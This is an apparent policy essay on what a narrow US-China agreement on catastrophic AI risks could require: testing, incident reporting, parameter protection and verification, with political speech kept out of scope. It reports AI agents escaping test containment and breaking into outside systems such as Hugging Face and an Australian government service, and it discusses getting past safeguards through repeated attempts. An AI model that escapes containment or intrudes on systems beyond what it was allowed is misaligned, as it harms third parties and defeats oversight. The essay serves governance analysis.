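Repression also makes it easier for a state to secretly break an agreement. In April 1979, four years after a treaty banning biological weapons took effect, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and no Soviet newspaper or court could challenge them. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

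China has similar weaknesses. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. Wang describes how Xi's government has crushed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers. An engineer who found that a Chinese laboratory had hidden a model's escape would have few safe ways to tell the public. Local officials might also hide the escape from Beijing, so even a sincere central government could fail to report it.

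Some Chinese legal scholars want to protect such an engineer. A ChinaFile contributor describes a draft AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would make companies pay a penalty of at least twelve months' wages for retaliating against a whistleblower. Even if the draft became law, the engineer would still need a court willing to rule against a company that the state considered important.

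American promises have a different weakness. The same contributor notes that the United States is still debating how far to protect AI workers who report dangers. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese observers doubt that Congress or a future president would honour an agreement. A free press can expose a broken American promise, but it cannot stop a president from withdrawing. Some of these observers also fear that Washington would later use China's concessions as evidence that China was "non-compliant".

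This objection rules out agreements that depend on restraint outsiders cannot observe. If two governments merely promised to stop training models above a certain size, one could comply and fall behind while the other continued in secret, however well the promise was worded.

The objection is much weaker against parallel action, because an American company that improves its protection against theft is safer even if Chinese companies do nothing. It is also weaker where outsiders could discover a breach, for example by finding copies of a model running on their own machines. A narrow agreement should therefore consist mainly of duties like these, and treat promises about hidden activity as doubtful until someone can check them.

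### If permanent dictatorship is the catastrophe

Leaving repression out of the talks looks more questionable if AI could make it permanent. The China Media Project quotes the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who says the catastrophic risks include AI that helps authoritarian regimes "manipulate information flows and carefully shape public opinion". On that view, an agreement that omitted censorship would not cover all the catastrophic risks.

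There is some evidence for this concern. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that the Chinese Communist Party is using language models and other AI systems to automate censorship, strengthen surveillance and suppress dissent before it starts. Wang explains how expanding surveillance can make it harder to organise against surveillance. People who want to oppose facial recognition have to find one another, communicate and act together, and surveillance exposes each step to the police.

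Supporters of a narrow agreement can answer that adding this danger to the talks would not reduce it. Beijing would reject a clause against entrenching the Party. The Chinese dissidents whose liberty the critics want to defend would then be no freer, and no better protected from an engineered pathogen that could kill them.

That reply works only if the agreement does not strengthen the regime. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship as bad as a global pandemic should reject a deal that raises the chance of such a dictatorship more than it lowers the chance of a pandemic. Nobody can calculate those probabilities well, but the terms of the deal provide some guidance. A requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA would hardly help a government control its citizens, while a transfer of advanced chips might help a lot if the police could use them.

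A rule reserving powerful AI for governments would be particularly dangerous, because it would take AI away from people who might use it to resist the state. Negotiators may find it natural to promise to keep such models from "non-state actors", since terrorists are the usual example, but the term literally also covers companies, universities and independent groups. The rule should instead restrict specific dangerous abilities and let anyone with a legitimate need seek authorisation.

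The danger of entrenchment is therefore a decisive objection to agreements that supply tools of repression or give states a monopoly on advanced AI, but not to an agreement limited to pathogens, escaped AI systems and unauthorised copying. Kimmel would respond to censorship by taking countermeasures and spreading American AI. That could give people abroad an alternative to censored models, but it would do little for someone in China who cannot legally use American ones.

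### Attention to present abuses

Some critics worry more about what officials will neglect while negotiating an agreement than about its text. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Censorship and surveillance already harm people, and a runaway AI system may never cause a catastrophe.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe draws the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. It reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential threats from AI, while others read about its present harms or benefits, or read nothing. Participants then rated how likely various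 outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Stories about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the stories seemed to lower by 0.42 points, on a ten-point scale, people's ratings of how much present harms would matter. This effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

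This is good evidence about how readers react to headlines, but weak evidence about diplomats, who have limited time and may want to avoid offending the other side. In February 2009, on her way to Beijing, Hillary Clinton dismayed human rights groups by saying that pressing China on human rights could not interfere with work on the economic crisis, climate change and security. She did criticise Chinese internet controls in a major speech eleven months later, but safety talks could easily lead diplomats to hold back such criticism again.

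Meanwhile, the abuses continue. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that new surveillance and censorship technologies appeared in July, the same month that China launched a global AI alliance. A government could meet this objection by continuing its human rights work during the talks. That would mostly require staff and public statements, and rejecting the agreement would provide neither.

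### Separate forums

Governments can discuss safety and speech in different forums and pursue both at once. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest separate tracks for export controls and international regulation. Xue Lan, one of the academics Sanders invited, speaks of "safe zones" where the two countries have mutual interests. Human rights could also have a separate track, with different officials, and progress in one forum would not have to depend on progress in the other. The Helsinki Final Act, by contrast, put security and human rights in one document.

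The United States and China have discussed human rights in separate talks before. They held a human rights dialogue in Washington in August 2015, a month before Obama and Xi agreed not to steal trade secrets online. The EU and China held the 40th round of their human rights dialogue in June 2025. Some forums don't need Beijing's consent. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. China did not sign it, Wang notes, but its members can still set rules for one another.

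A separate forum can also become a place to send complaints that nobody intends to address. The US-China human rights dialogue last met in 2015, under Obama, and neither the first Trump administration nor Biden's revived it. Rights groups have repeatedly asked the EU to suspend its own dialogue with China because it achieves so little. At the UN Human Rights Council in October 2022, China and its supporters defeated a proposal to debate abuses in Xinjiang by 19 votes to 17. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends free expression online. The United States can't credibly propose moving speech to a separate forum while it is leaving forums of that kind.

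The safety agreement should therefore leave both governments free to criticise each other. Chinese officials may ask for a calmer atmosphere, and Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. Washington could agree to delay a tariff announcement by a week without giving up any principle. But if Beijing made an incident channel conditional on American officials no longer mentioning Xinjiang, it would be bringing speech back into the talks.

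## What could a narrow agreement require of developers?

Developers in China and the West have already promised some of what an agreement on catastrophic risks would require, such as testing models before release and telling the public about the models' limits. California and the EU also legally require developers to report serious incidents. An agreement could start from these duties, which require little or no judgement about political speech. Stricter duties, such as holding back a dangerous model, would be harder to agree on, especially for models that anyone can download.

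### Promises and laws already in place

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a similar pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign.

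AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese pledge as closely mirroring the Seoul one, and their methods do match. Under both, companies should attack their own models to find weaknesses, put someone in charge of risk, and publish what a model can and cannot do. The dangers they cover are less alike. The Chinese text does not mention weapons. For large models, it prioritizes testing reasoning, decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare and law. It treats loss of control only as a research subject, in a line about "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

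The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The Chinese companies promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but did not say what they would do if a model failed to meet one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing wanted to encourage the industry.

| | Chinese pledge | Seoul pledge | SB 53 (California) | EU code |
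|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Safety measures and model limits | Safety framework | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
| Testing | Before release or update | Before deployment | Results published at release | Full report to the regulator before release |
| Incident reports | Internal response plan | No deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
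| Model parameters | General data and infrastructure security | Protection from theft | Company must publish its approach | Protection from theft |
| Withholding a model | No promise | If risks exceed the company's own thresholds | Not required | If risks are not acceptable |
| Legal force | None | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind |

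The Chinese pledge may have more force than the table suggests. Singer points out that China's industry ministry guides the alliance behind it, and that an earlier pledge by the same alliance laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The closest American equivalent is a two-page accord that President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks. It creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

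In the Chinese pledge, companies promise to prevent "unauthorized outputs" by their models. A treaty should leave this phrase out. It appears in a paragraph on data security, so it probably refers to leaks of private information, but a regulator could also apply it to a forbidden answer about Tiananmen.

### Which developers would have to comply

Existing rules mostly cover developers based on how much computing power they use. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic proposed in June that Congress use the EU's threshold, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

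A treaty that used either the EU's or California's threshold for training operations would have missed an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which did badly in CAISI's 2025 tests of safeguards. R1 was built on a model that used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion word fragments. Researchers estimate training operations by multiplying those two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A revenue test could also exempt companies that give their models away.

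An agreement could instead cover any developer whose model scores close to the best models on a few general tests of ability. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wants to move eventually from basing coverage on computing power to basing it on capability, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. Computing power would still be useful as an early warning, since a developer knows how much it will use before the model exists.

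### Six duties, from least to most demanding

| Duty | Trigger | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Company develops a frontier model | Explain tests, thresholds and responses for the three dangers | The document and a record of changes |
| Test for the three dangers | Before release, and before giving an agent internet access | Run agreed tests | Scores, methods and model version |
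| Report serious incidents | Company discovers one | Notify its own government, which alerts others affected | A dated notice |
| Protect parameters | Model reaches an agreed level of ability | Limit access and cap outgoing data | Audit results |
| Maintain safeguards | Model would give weapons uplift without them | Keep resistance to attack above an agreed level | Results of repeated attacks by testers |
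| Delay or withhold a model | Danger stays above the threshold despite safeguards | Stop release until a new test succeeds | Failed test and written decision |

An agreement that does not cover speech needs content-neutral duties, meaning duties that companies can meet and others can check without deciding which political statements are acceptable.

**Publishing a framework** takes mostly staff time, and many American developers already do it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law require it. The duty is content-neutral if the agreement requires chapters only on weapons, loss of control and self-replication. But companies choose their own thresholds and can relax them, as Anthropic did with self-replication. Requiring them to explain each change would at least make the changes visible.

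Testing models can be expensive. A computer can check unattended whether a model is able to copy itself, but uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, need volunteers and expert graders. Developers could run automated tests on every model and reserve uplift trials for those that score high. The testing requirement stays content-neutral as long as every restricted question concerns a weapon.

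A shared test also needs a threshold that both sides can read. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to disclose its process for vetting models only to companies that might choose to take part. A Chinese developer cannot adopt a standard it is not allowed to see. The Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical dangers may be the easiest topics for starting technical exchanges, because neither government wants third parties to gain the ability to cause them. Hacking is more sensitive because Washington accuses Beijing of breaking into American infrastructure.

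**Reporting an incident** takes little effort, but it can embarrass a company, and companies that search harder will find more incidents to report. An agreement should therefore penalise hiding an incident more heavily than having one. The duty to report is content-neutral if the agreement defines an incident as something that happened to a computer, an account or a weapon, and not as the spread of an opinion.

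An agreement could require developers to protect model parameters from theft. This would involve no judgement about what a model says, and companies also want the protection for commercial reasons. It does slow down researchers, who need permission to use files they could once copy freely. Auditors could confirm that the controls work without revealing details that would help thieves.

**Maintaining safeguards** uses extra computing power and blocks some harmless requests. It can be content-neutral only if the attack tests cover only weapons. Setting the required level of protection is also difficult. If a safeguard stops 95 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 times has about a 51 percent chance of getting through (1 − 0.95¹⁴). An agreement could instead base this level on how many hours skilled testers need to get a complete, useful answer.

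Governments already act on weak safeguards, but with less precise measures. The Asia Society recounts that the US Commerce Department used export rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, because adversaries might get around its safeguards. With an agreed test, a company could learn what to fix before a government barred all foreign users.

**Withholding a model** is the most expensive duty, because the company loses sales and may lose customers to rivals. It also requires someone with the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American system in which CAISI must test models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if it misses its deadline. A small agency with too many models to test would therefore not stop any releases. The Washington Examiner's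 *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a stronger bill, under which licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and an attorney general could ask a court to block one. It favours private verifiers because adequate tests do not exist yet. The lack of adequate tests is also a reason for a treaty to let experts revise the threshold.

A power to withhold models from release is content-neutral only if officials have to give their reasons. China's internet regulator can already refuse to register a chatbot for political reasons, so the power would add little there. In the United States, the power would be new, and a president who disliked a model's politics might use a safety review to delay its release. An agreement could let officials delay a model only if it failed a test for one of the three dangers, and require them to give the reason in writing and set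 a deadline for retesting.

Models must also be able to meet the threshold. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. If a treaty required proof that a model could never escape control, no developer could release one. The treaty could instead require models to pass specified tests, such as stopping when told to, and state that a model might behave differently outside those tests.

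### Models that anyone can download

Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), publish their models' parameters. An agreement that exempted these open-weight models would leave out many of China's most capable ones. Applying the ordinary rules to them would mean requiring safeguards that users can remove.

Testing and withholding are the two duties that change most. Before publishing parameters, a developer should test the model with its refusals trained away and without any outside filter, because a determined user could run it that way. If the model passes only with its safeguards on, the developer could still offer it as an online service, which the developer controls, but would keep the parameters private. Releasing in stages, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would leave time for this testing.

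Once a model's parameters are published, the developer's incident reports can cover only what it learns from others. Protecting the parameters matters only before publication. Removing dangerous material from the training data becomes more important because it is harder to undo than training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Beijing could reasonably object that a limit on publishing parameters would fall mainly on Chinese models, because American companies keep most of their best models private. Singer notes that Chinese open releases compete especially well abroad, and the Chinese pledge calls only for "appropriate safety measures" for them. Washington might have to offer something in return, as it would for any duty that burdens China more than the United States.

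An agreement could reduce the burden on developers by limiting only the danger that a new model adds. A new model adds little if people can already download an equally helpful one. But the starting point has to stay fixed. Suppose non-experts score 30 on a test of weapons planning with the tools available when the agreement begins, and the agreement bars any published model that raises the score by more than 10. Developers then publish four models, each raising the score by another 5. If testers compare each model with the previous one, all four pass, although the score has reached 50. The third model would fail if testers compared it with the original 30, because it brings the score to 45.

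A fixed starting point would also cause trouble if a developer outside the agreement published a model that scores 50, because it would bar developers inside the agreement from publishing a model that is no more dangerous. The parties could agree to raise the starting point in such a case, but not in response to a model that one of them had allowed in breach of the rule.

The limit should probably cover weapons but not ordinary hacking ability. Few people outside specialised laboratories need a model's help with nerve agents, but defenders need models that understand attacks. An open model from Z.ai, for example, helped Hugging Face contain OpenAI's escaped agent. Willison (2026) considers that episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

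### When an agent leaves its test environment

The incidents of 2026 show what a reporting duty would involve. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI said five days later that the agent was its own, according to Willison's timeline. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had bypassed their containment during security tests and reached the internet. OpenAI later found that the models had affected more outside organisations than it had first reported.

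That disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems, or about one run in 47,000. Each model had been doing a "capture the flag" exercise, which required it to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercise connected to the internet. Mascellino counts four such cases by the end of September.

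Fortune (2026) reports that the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July. A 15-day deadline counted from the incident would have expired long before anyone knew what had happened. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. An agreement should therefore also require developers to keep records of agent tests and check them regularly. This work is manageable, since Anthropic finished its search and published the results nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

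California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of these incidents. It makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a federal bill with similar reporting duties. A treaty that copied California's definition would not cover the kind of incident that has already crossed borders. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

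Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a server at a university in Shanghai. Staff there see an intrusion from an American address. If nobody explains it for five days, as happened to Hugging Face, Chinese officials may suspect the US government. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

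The American company would notify its own government, which would send a first notice to Beijing within a day and a fuller one within 15 days.

| The notice would include | It would leave out |
|---|---|
| When the agent entered the server, and when the company noticed | The model's parameters and design |
| The addresses of the affected Chinese computers | Victims in other countries, whom the company or its government would tell directly |
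| What the agent read, changed or copied | The full record of the test |
| Signs that let the university find any remaining copy or stolen password | Working instructions for exploiting a flaw nobody has fixed |
| Whether the agent has stopped, and how the company knows | Unrelated users' names and requests |
| A contact who can answer technical questions | The model's answers on political subjects |

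Leaving unfixed flaws out of the notice matters because OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown one. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials worry that China's hackers use the reports. The notice could name the affected software and say that its maker is preparing a repair. Washington would want the same protection in reverse, since American agencies also collect unknown flaws.

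A notice would help the university find and close the breach, but it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident. A government could order a break-in and later blame a runaway agent. The victim's government should therefore remain free to investigate and respond, and the notice should not excuse the intrusion.

### A scope clause and an exclusion clause

Two short clauses could set the limits of the agreement. The first says what it covers:

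> This agreement applies when an AI system does any of the following:
> (1) gives an unauthorised person substantial help in making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what other available tools provide;
> (2) enters a computer or account without permission, disables its own controls, or keeps running after an order to stop, when its operator did not intend it to do so;
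> (3) copies itself to another computer and runs there, unless both its operator and that computer's owner have approved.

The second says what it does not cover:

> A statement that an AI system produces or withholds about politics, religion, history or society is not an incident or a breach, whatever its effect on public opinion or public order. No party may use this agreement to seek information about the people who requested or read such statements, or to ask for the statements to be changed. A party may refuse any such request without giving a reason. This clause does not protect help with a weapon under point 1.

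Suppose Beijing reports a "serious safety incident" because an American chatbot told users in China that soldiers killed protesters in 1989. The scope clause doesn't cover that answer, because it involves no help with a weapon, no entry into a computer and no copying. If Beijing argues that the answer threatens public order, the exclusion clause rules out that argument. Washington can then refuse to act without debating Chinese history or the meaning of "safety", a word that neither clause uses.

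Point 2 would also not cover a Chinese chatbot that gave the same answer against its developer's instructions, as long as the developer could still switch it off. The same exclusion would let Beijing refuse to act if Washington complained that a Chinese model had invented a career for Liu Xiaobo or refused to discuss him.

Cases that combine a break-in with banned speech are more difficult. An escaped agent might break into a television station's computers and broadcast a banned account of the protests. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents already grade some attacks partly by how widely they spread "illegal and harmful" information. Under the sample clauses, only the break-in counts as an incident. The notice would list the station's computers and the changes the agent made to them, but not the text of the broadcast. The company would have to fix the escape regardless of what the agent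 broadcast.

A government could also disguise a political request as a weapons request. It might claim that an exiled journalist had asked a chatbot about nerve agents, and demand the account records. The exclusion clause would not clearly stop this, because the alleged questions concern a weapon. The safest agreement would include no duty to hand over user records. Police could still request them through existing legal channels, where a court may be able to refuse.

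Point 3 requires the computer owner's approval because a criminal might deliberately launch a self-copying agent. If anyone's approval were enough, the criminal's own would exempt the agent. Dissidents who installed an uncensored model on their own servers would be outside the clause, since both the operator and the owner had agreed. Intelligence agencies may object that point 3 would also cover their own self-copying spying tools. Point 2 avoids that objection because it covers only what the operator did not intend, which excludes deliberate espionage.

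### Amodei, the Manchester Compact and Abiri

Three proposals from November 2026 go beyond incident reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and government power over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, developers could have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

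The first two principles match the duties to publish and test, and none of the five requires a judgement about political speech. The speed limit would be the hardest to put into a treaty, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is using an unreleased model in its own research. Evaluators inside the company might be able to tell, but neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators into its leading laboratories. Amodei also wants Washington to coordinate with China while "holding the line" on chip exports. Doing both would strengthen Beijing's suspicion that safety rules are meant to preserve an American lead.

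Critics also object to Amodei as the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low. On that view, a treaty that adopted leading companies' current practice would make inadequate precautions look sufficient. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that American states can exceed, and a treaty could likewise let its parties set stricter rules.

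Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is broader. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check them, and the public can be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm". Incident reports and independent checks could fit a narrow agreement almost unchanged, but the last guardrail could not, because each government would decide for itself what counts as harm, and Beijing includes some political speech. The drafters could keep that guardrail's aim of denying AI to "bad actors" by barring only help with weapons.

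Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the plan needs the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Waiting could make British rules fit the international ones, but it leaves British negotiators without a domestic law to offer as a model.

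The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026), argues that Washington and Beijing should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because incident notices work only after something has gone wrong. He thinks one obstacle is the idea, now American policy, that AI companies should police themselves. Trump told reporters the same when he signed the September accord.

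Requiring tests before release would take more legal change in the United States than in China, where Beijing could add the requirement to its existing registration of chatbots. The United States has no such general requirement, and the Asia Society reports that some people there see even voluntary review as the start of a licensing system. Washington could begin by requiring developers to run the tests and publish the results, without giving any official the power to stop a release. A developer could still ignore the results and release a dangerous model, but foreign governments and customers would know about the danger.

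## Could compliance be checked without inspecting political content?

A published test result reassures a rival government only if that government believes it. The United States and China would each want to know that the other's developers ran the biology test, and ran it on the models they sell. Foreign officials could check this by searching a company's computers, but they would also see users' conversations, political filters and trade secrets. Most of the duties in a narrow agreement can be checked with far less access.

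### What a checker would have to see

| Duty | What a foreign checker needs | What this could reveal by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The public document | Nothing private |
| Test for the three dangers | The model, the questions and proof that the same model is in use | Unannounced abilities, and political refusals if the questions stray |
| Report serious incidents | Records from the machines involved | Users' requests and unfixed software flaws |
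| Protect parameters | Access rules and measurements of outgoing data | Security arrangements that would help a thief |
| Maintain safeguards | The working filters, or the results of attacks on them | Hidden instructions and lists of banned political terms |
| Delay or withhold a model | Which models the company is running, and for whom | Unreleased products and secret customers |

Checking the duty to maintain safeguards brings an inspector closer to political censorship than checking any other duty. Developers usually put hidden instructions in front of every conversation. An American inspector who read a Chinese company's instructions on nerve agents might find its instructions on Taiwan on the same page. The company's keyword library would reveal even more, because each week's additions show which scandals worry officials. An inspector can avoid reading either one by trying to get past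 the filters from outside, using only weapons questions, and counting how many get a useful answer.

Inspecting user logs can put people in danger. A Chinese official searching an American company's logs for weapons projects could come across a Uyghur exile asking about relatives in Xinjiang. Training data can contain private conversations, and its make-up is a trade secret. Gaps in Chinese training data would also show what the censors had removed.

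*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more thorough system for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Developers would declare their models' parameters, code, and training and usage data. Special hardware would keep this information confidential and reveal little more than whether the developer had complied.

Companies may resist even careful inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty, because they feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, which left the treaty without inspections. The paper suggests inspecting only the largest groups of AI chips.

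### Where rivals can safely work together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) weighs four risks of doing safety research with a rival, in each of four research areas. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It might also let the rival commit sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

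| Area | Example | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a rival may build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | A shared definition of an AI incident | Governments may bend standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A rival may use general-purpose tools for dangerous work, or tamper with them |
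| Evaluation | Joint tests of hacking ability | The tests may require secret knowledge, and ways of getting a model's best performance can also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on the other two areas. Verification can often be limited to confirming a claim both sides already know about, without revealing anything new. Protocols are mostly a record of what both sides already know. The ranking is based on argument and precedent, not an experiment, and it does not mean rivals should avoid the harder areas. Even a narrow agreement would involve evaluation, which is one of them, because it requires developers to test for weapons uplift.

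Bucknall and colleagues compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. The host could inspect the plane before take-off to check that it carried only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Ordinary cameras were limited to a resolution of 30 centimetres, fine enough to tell a tank from a truck but too coarse to recognise a face.

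The Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of the images inspectors could take. An AI agreement could similarly limit how much detail inspectors receive from a test, whether the full text of the answers, a score for each question, or a single pass or fail. But the Open Skies limit applied equally to everything under the plane, while a tester who can choose the questions could use even a pass-or-fail result to check what a model says about Tiananmen. An AI agreement would therefore have to limit the questions as well as the results.

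The resolution limit also did not prevent disputes over access. The United States left the treaty in 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, and Russia left the following year.

### Counting chips and data centres

Counting chips requires the least contact with model outputs. Each government would first declare its large data centres and the AI chips in them. Checkers would compare the declarations with sales records, which is feasible because only a few companies make advanced chips. They would also search satellite images for undeclared sites, much as the superpowers once looked for missile silos. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They would see the equipment but no conversations with the models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About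 AI Development*, think such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

Small data centres are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, the power drawn by roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

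Sales records also leave gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave roughly a million unaccounted for, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a 100,000-chip site on the seabed is technically feasible, but that satellites would have a good chance of spotting its construction.

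A dangerous model may not need a training site large enough for satellites to spot. The model underlying DeepSeek's poorly safeguarded R1 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A thousand of them could have trained that model in about 95 days, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

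A chip count also shows only what a country could do, not whether a company tested its model or left its weapons filter on. It would be better for verifying a cap on computing power than for verifying the duties in a narrow agreement. Here it would mainly show which companies are large enough to need checking.

A checker could learn more from devices that monitor chip activity, but at greater risk to users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would tap a data centre's network traffic and process it for later checks that both sides could trust. If the data centre ran a chatbot, that traffic would include users' questions, so the gateway would have to hide their text from the checker. The design is still a schematic.

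### A test that neither side can look inside

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a model without showing the developer the questions or giving the tester the model. The test runs in an enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

1. The developer and the tester agree on the model, the kind of test and who will receive the result.
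2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special control.
3. The chip produces a signed hash, a short code computed from the software in the enclave. Each side checks that the code matches the software it expects.
4. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted.
5. Each side reviews the other's program. Either can black out secret parts, provided that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
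6. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test and releases the agreed result. The parties then close the enclave.

Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had seen before. The questions covered chemical and biological weapons, hate speech and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, decrypted and graded the answers, so they saw much more than a pass or fail. Singapore's AI safety institute used the same method with its own private questions about content considered harmful in Singapore. An enclave therefore does not prevent a test from covering speech, and it would hide a question about Tiananmen just as effectively as one about anthrax.

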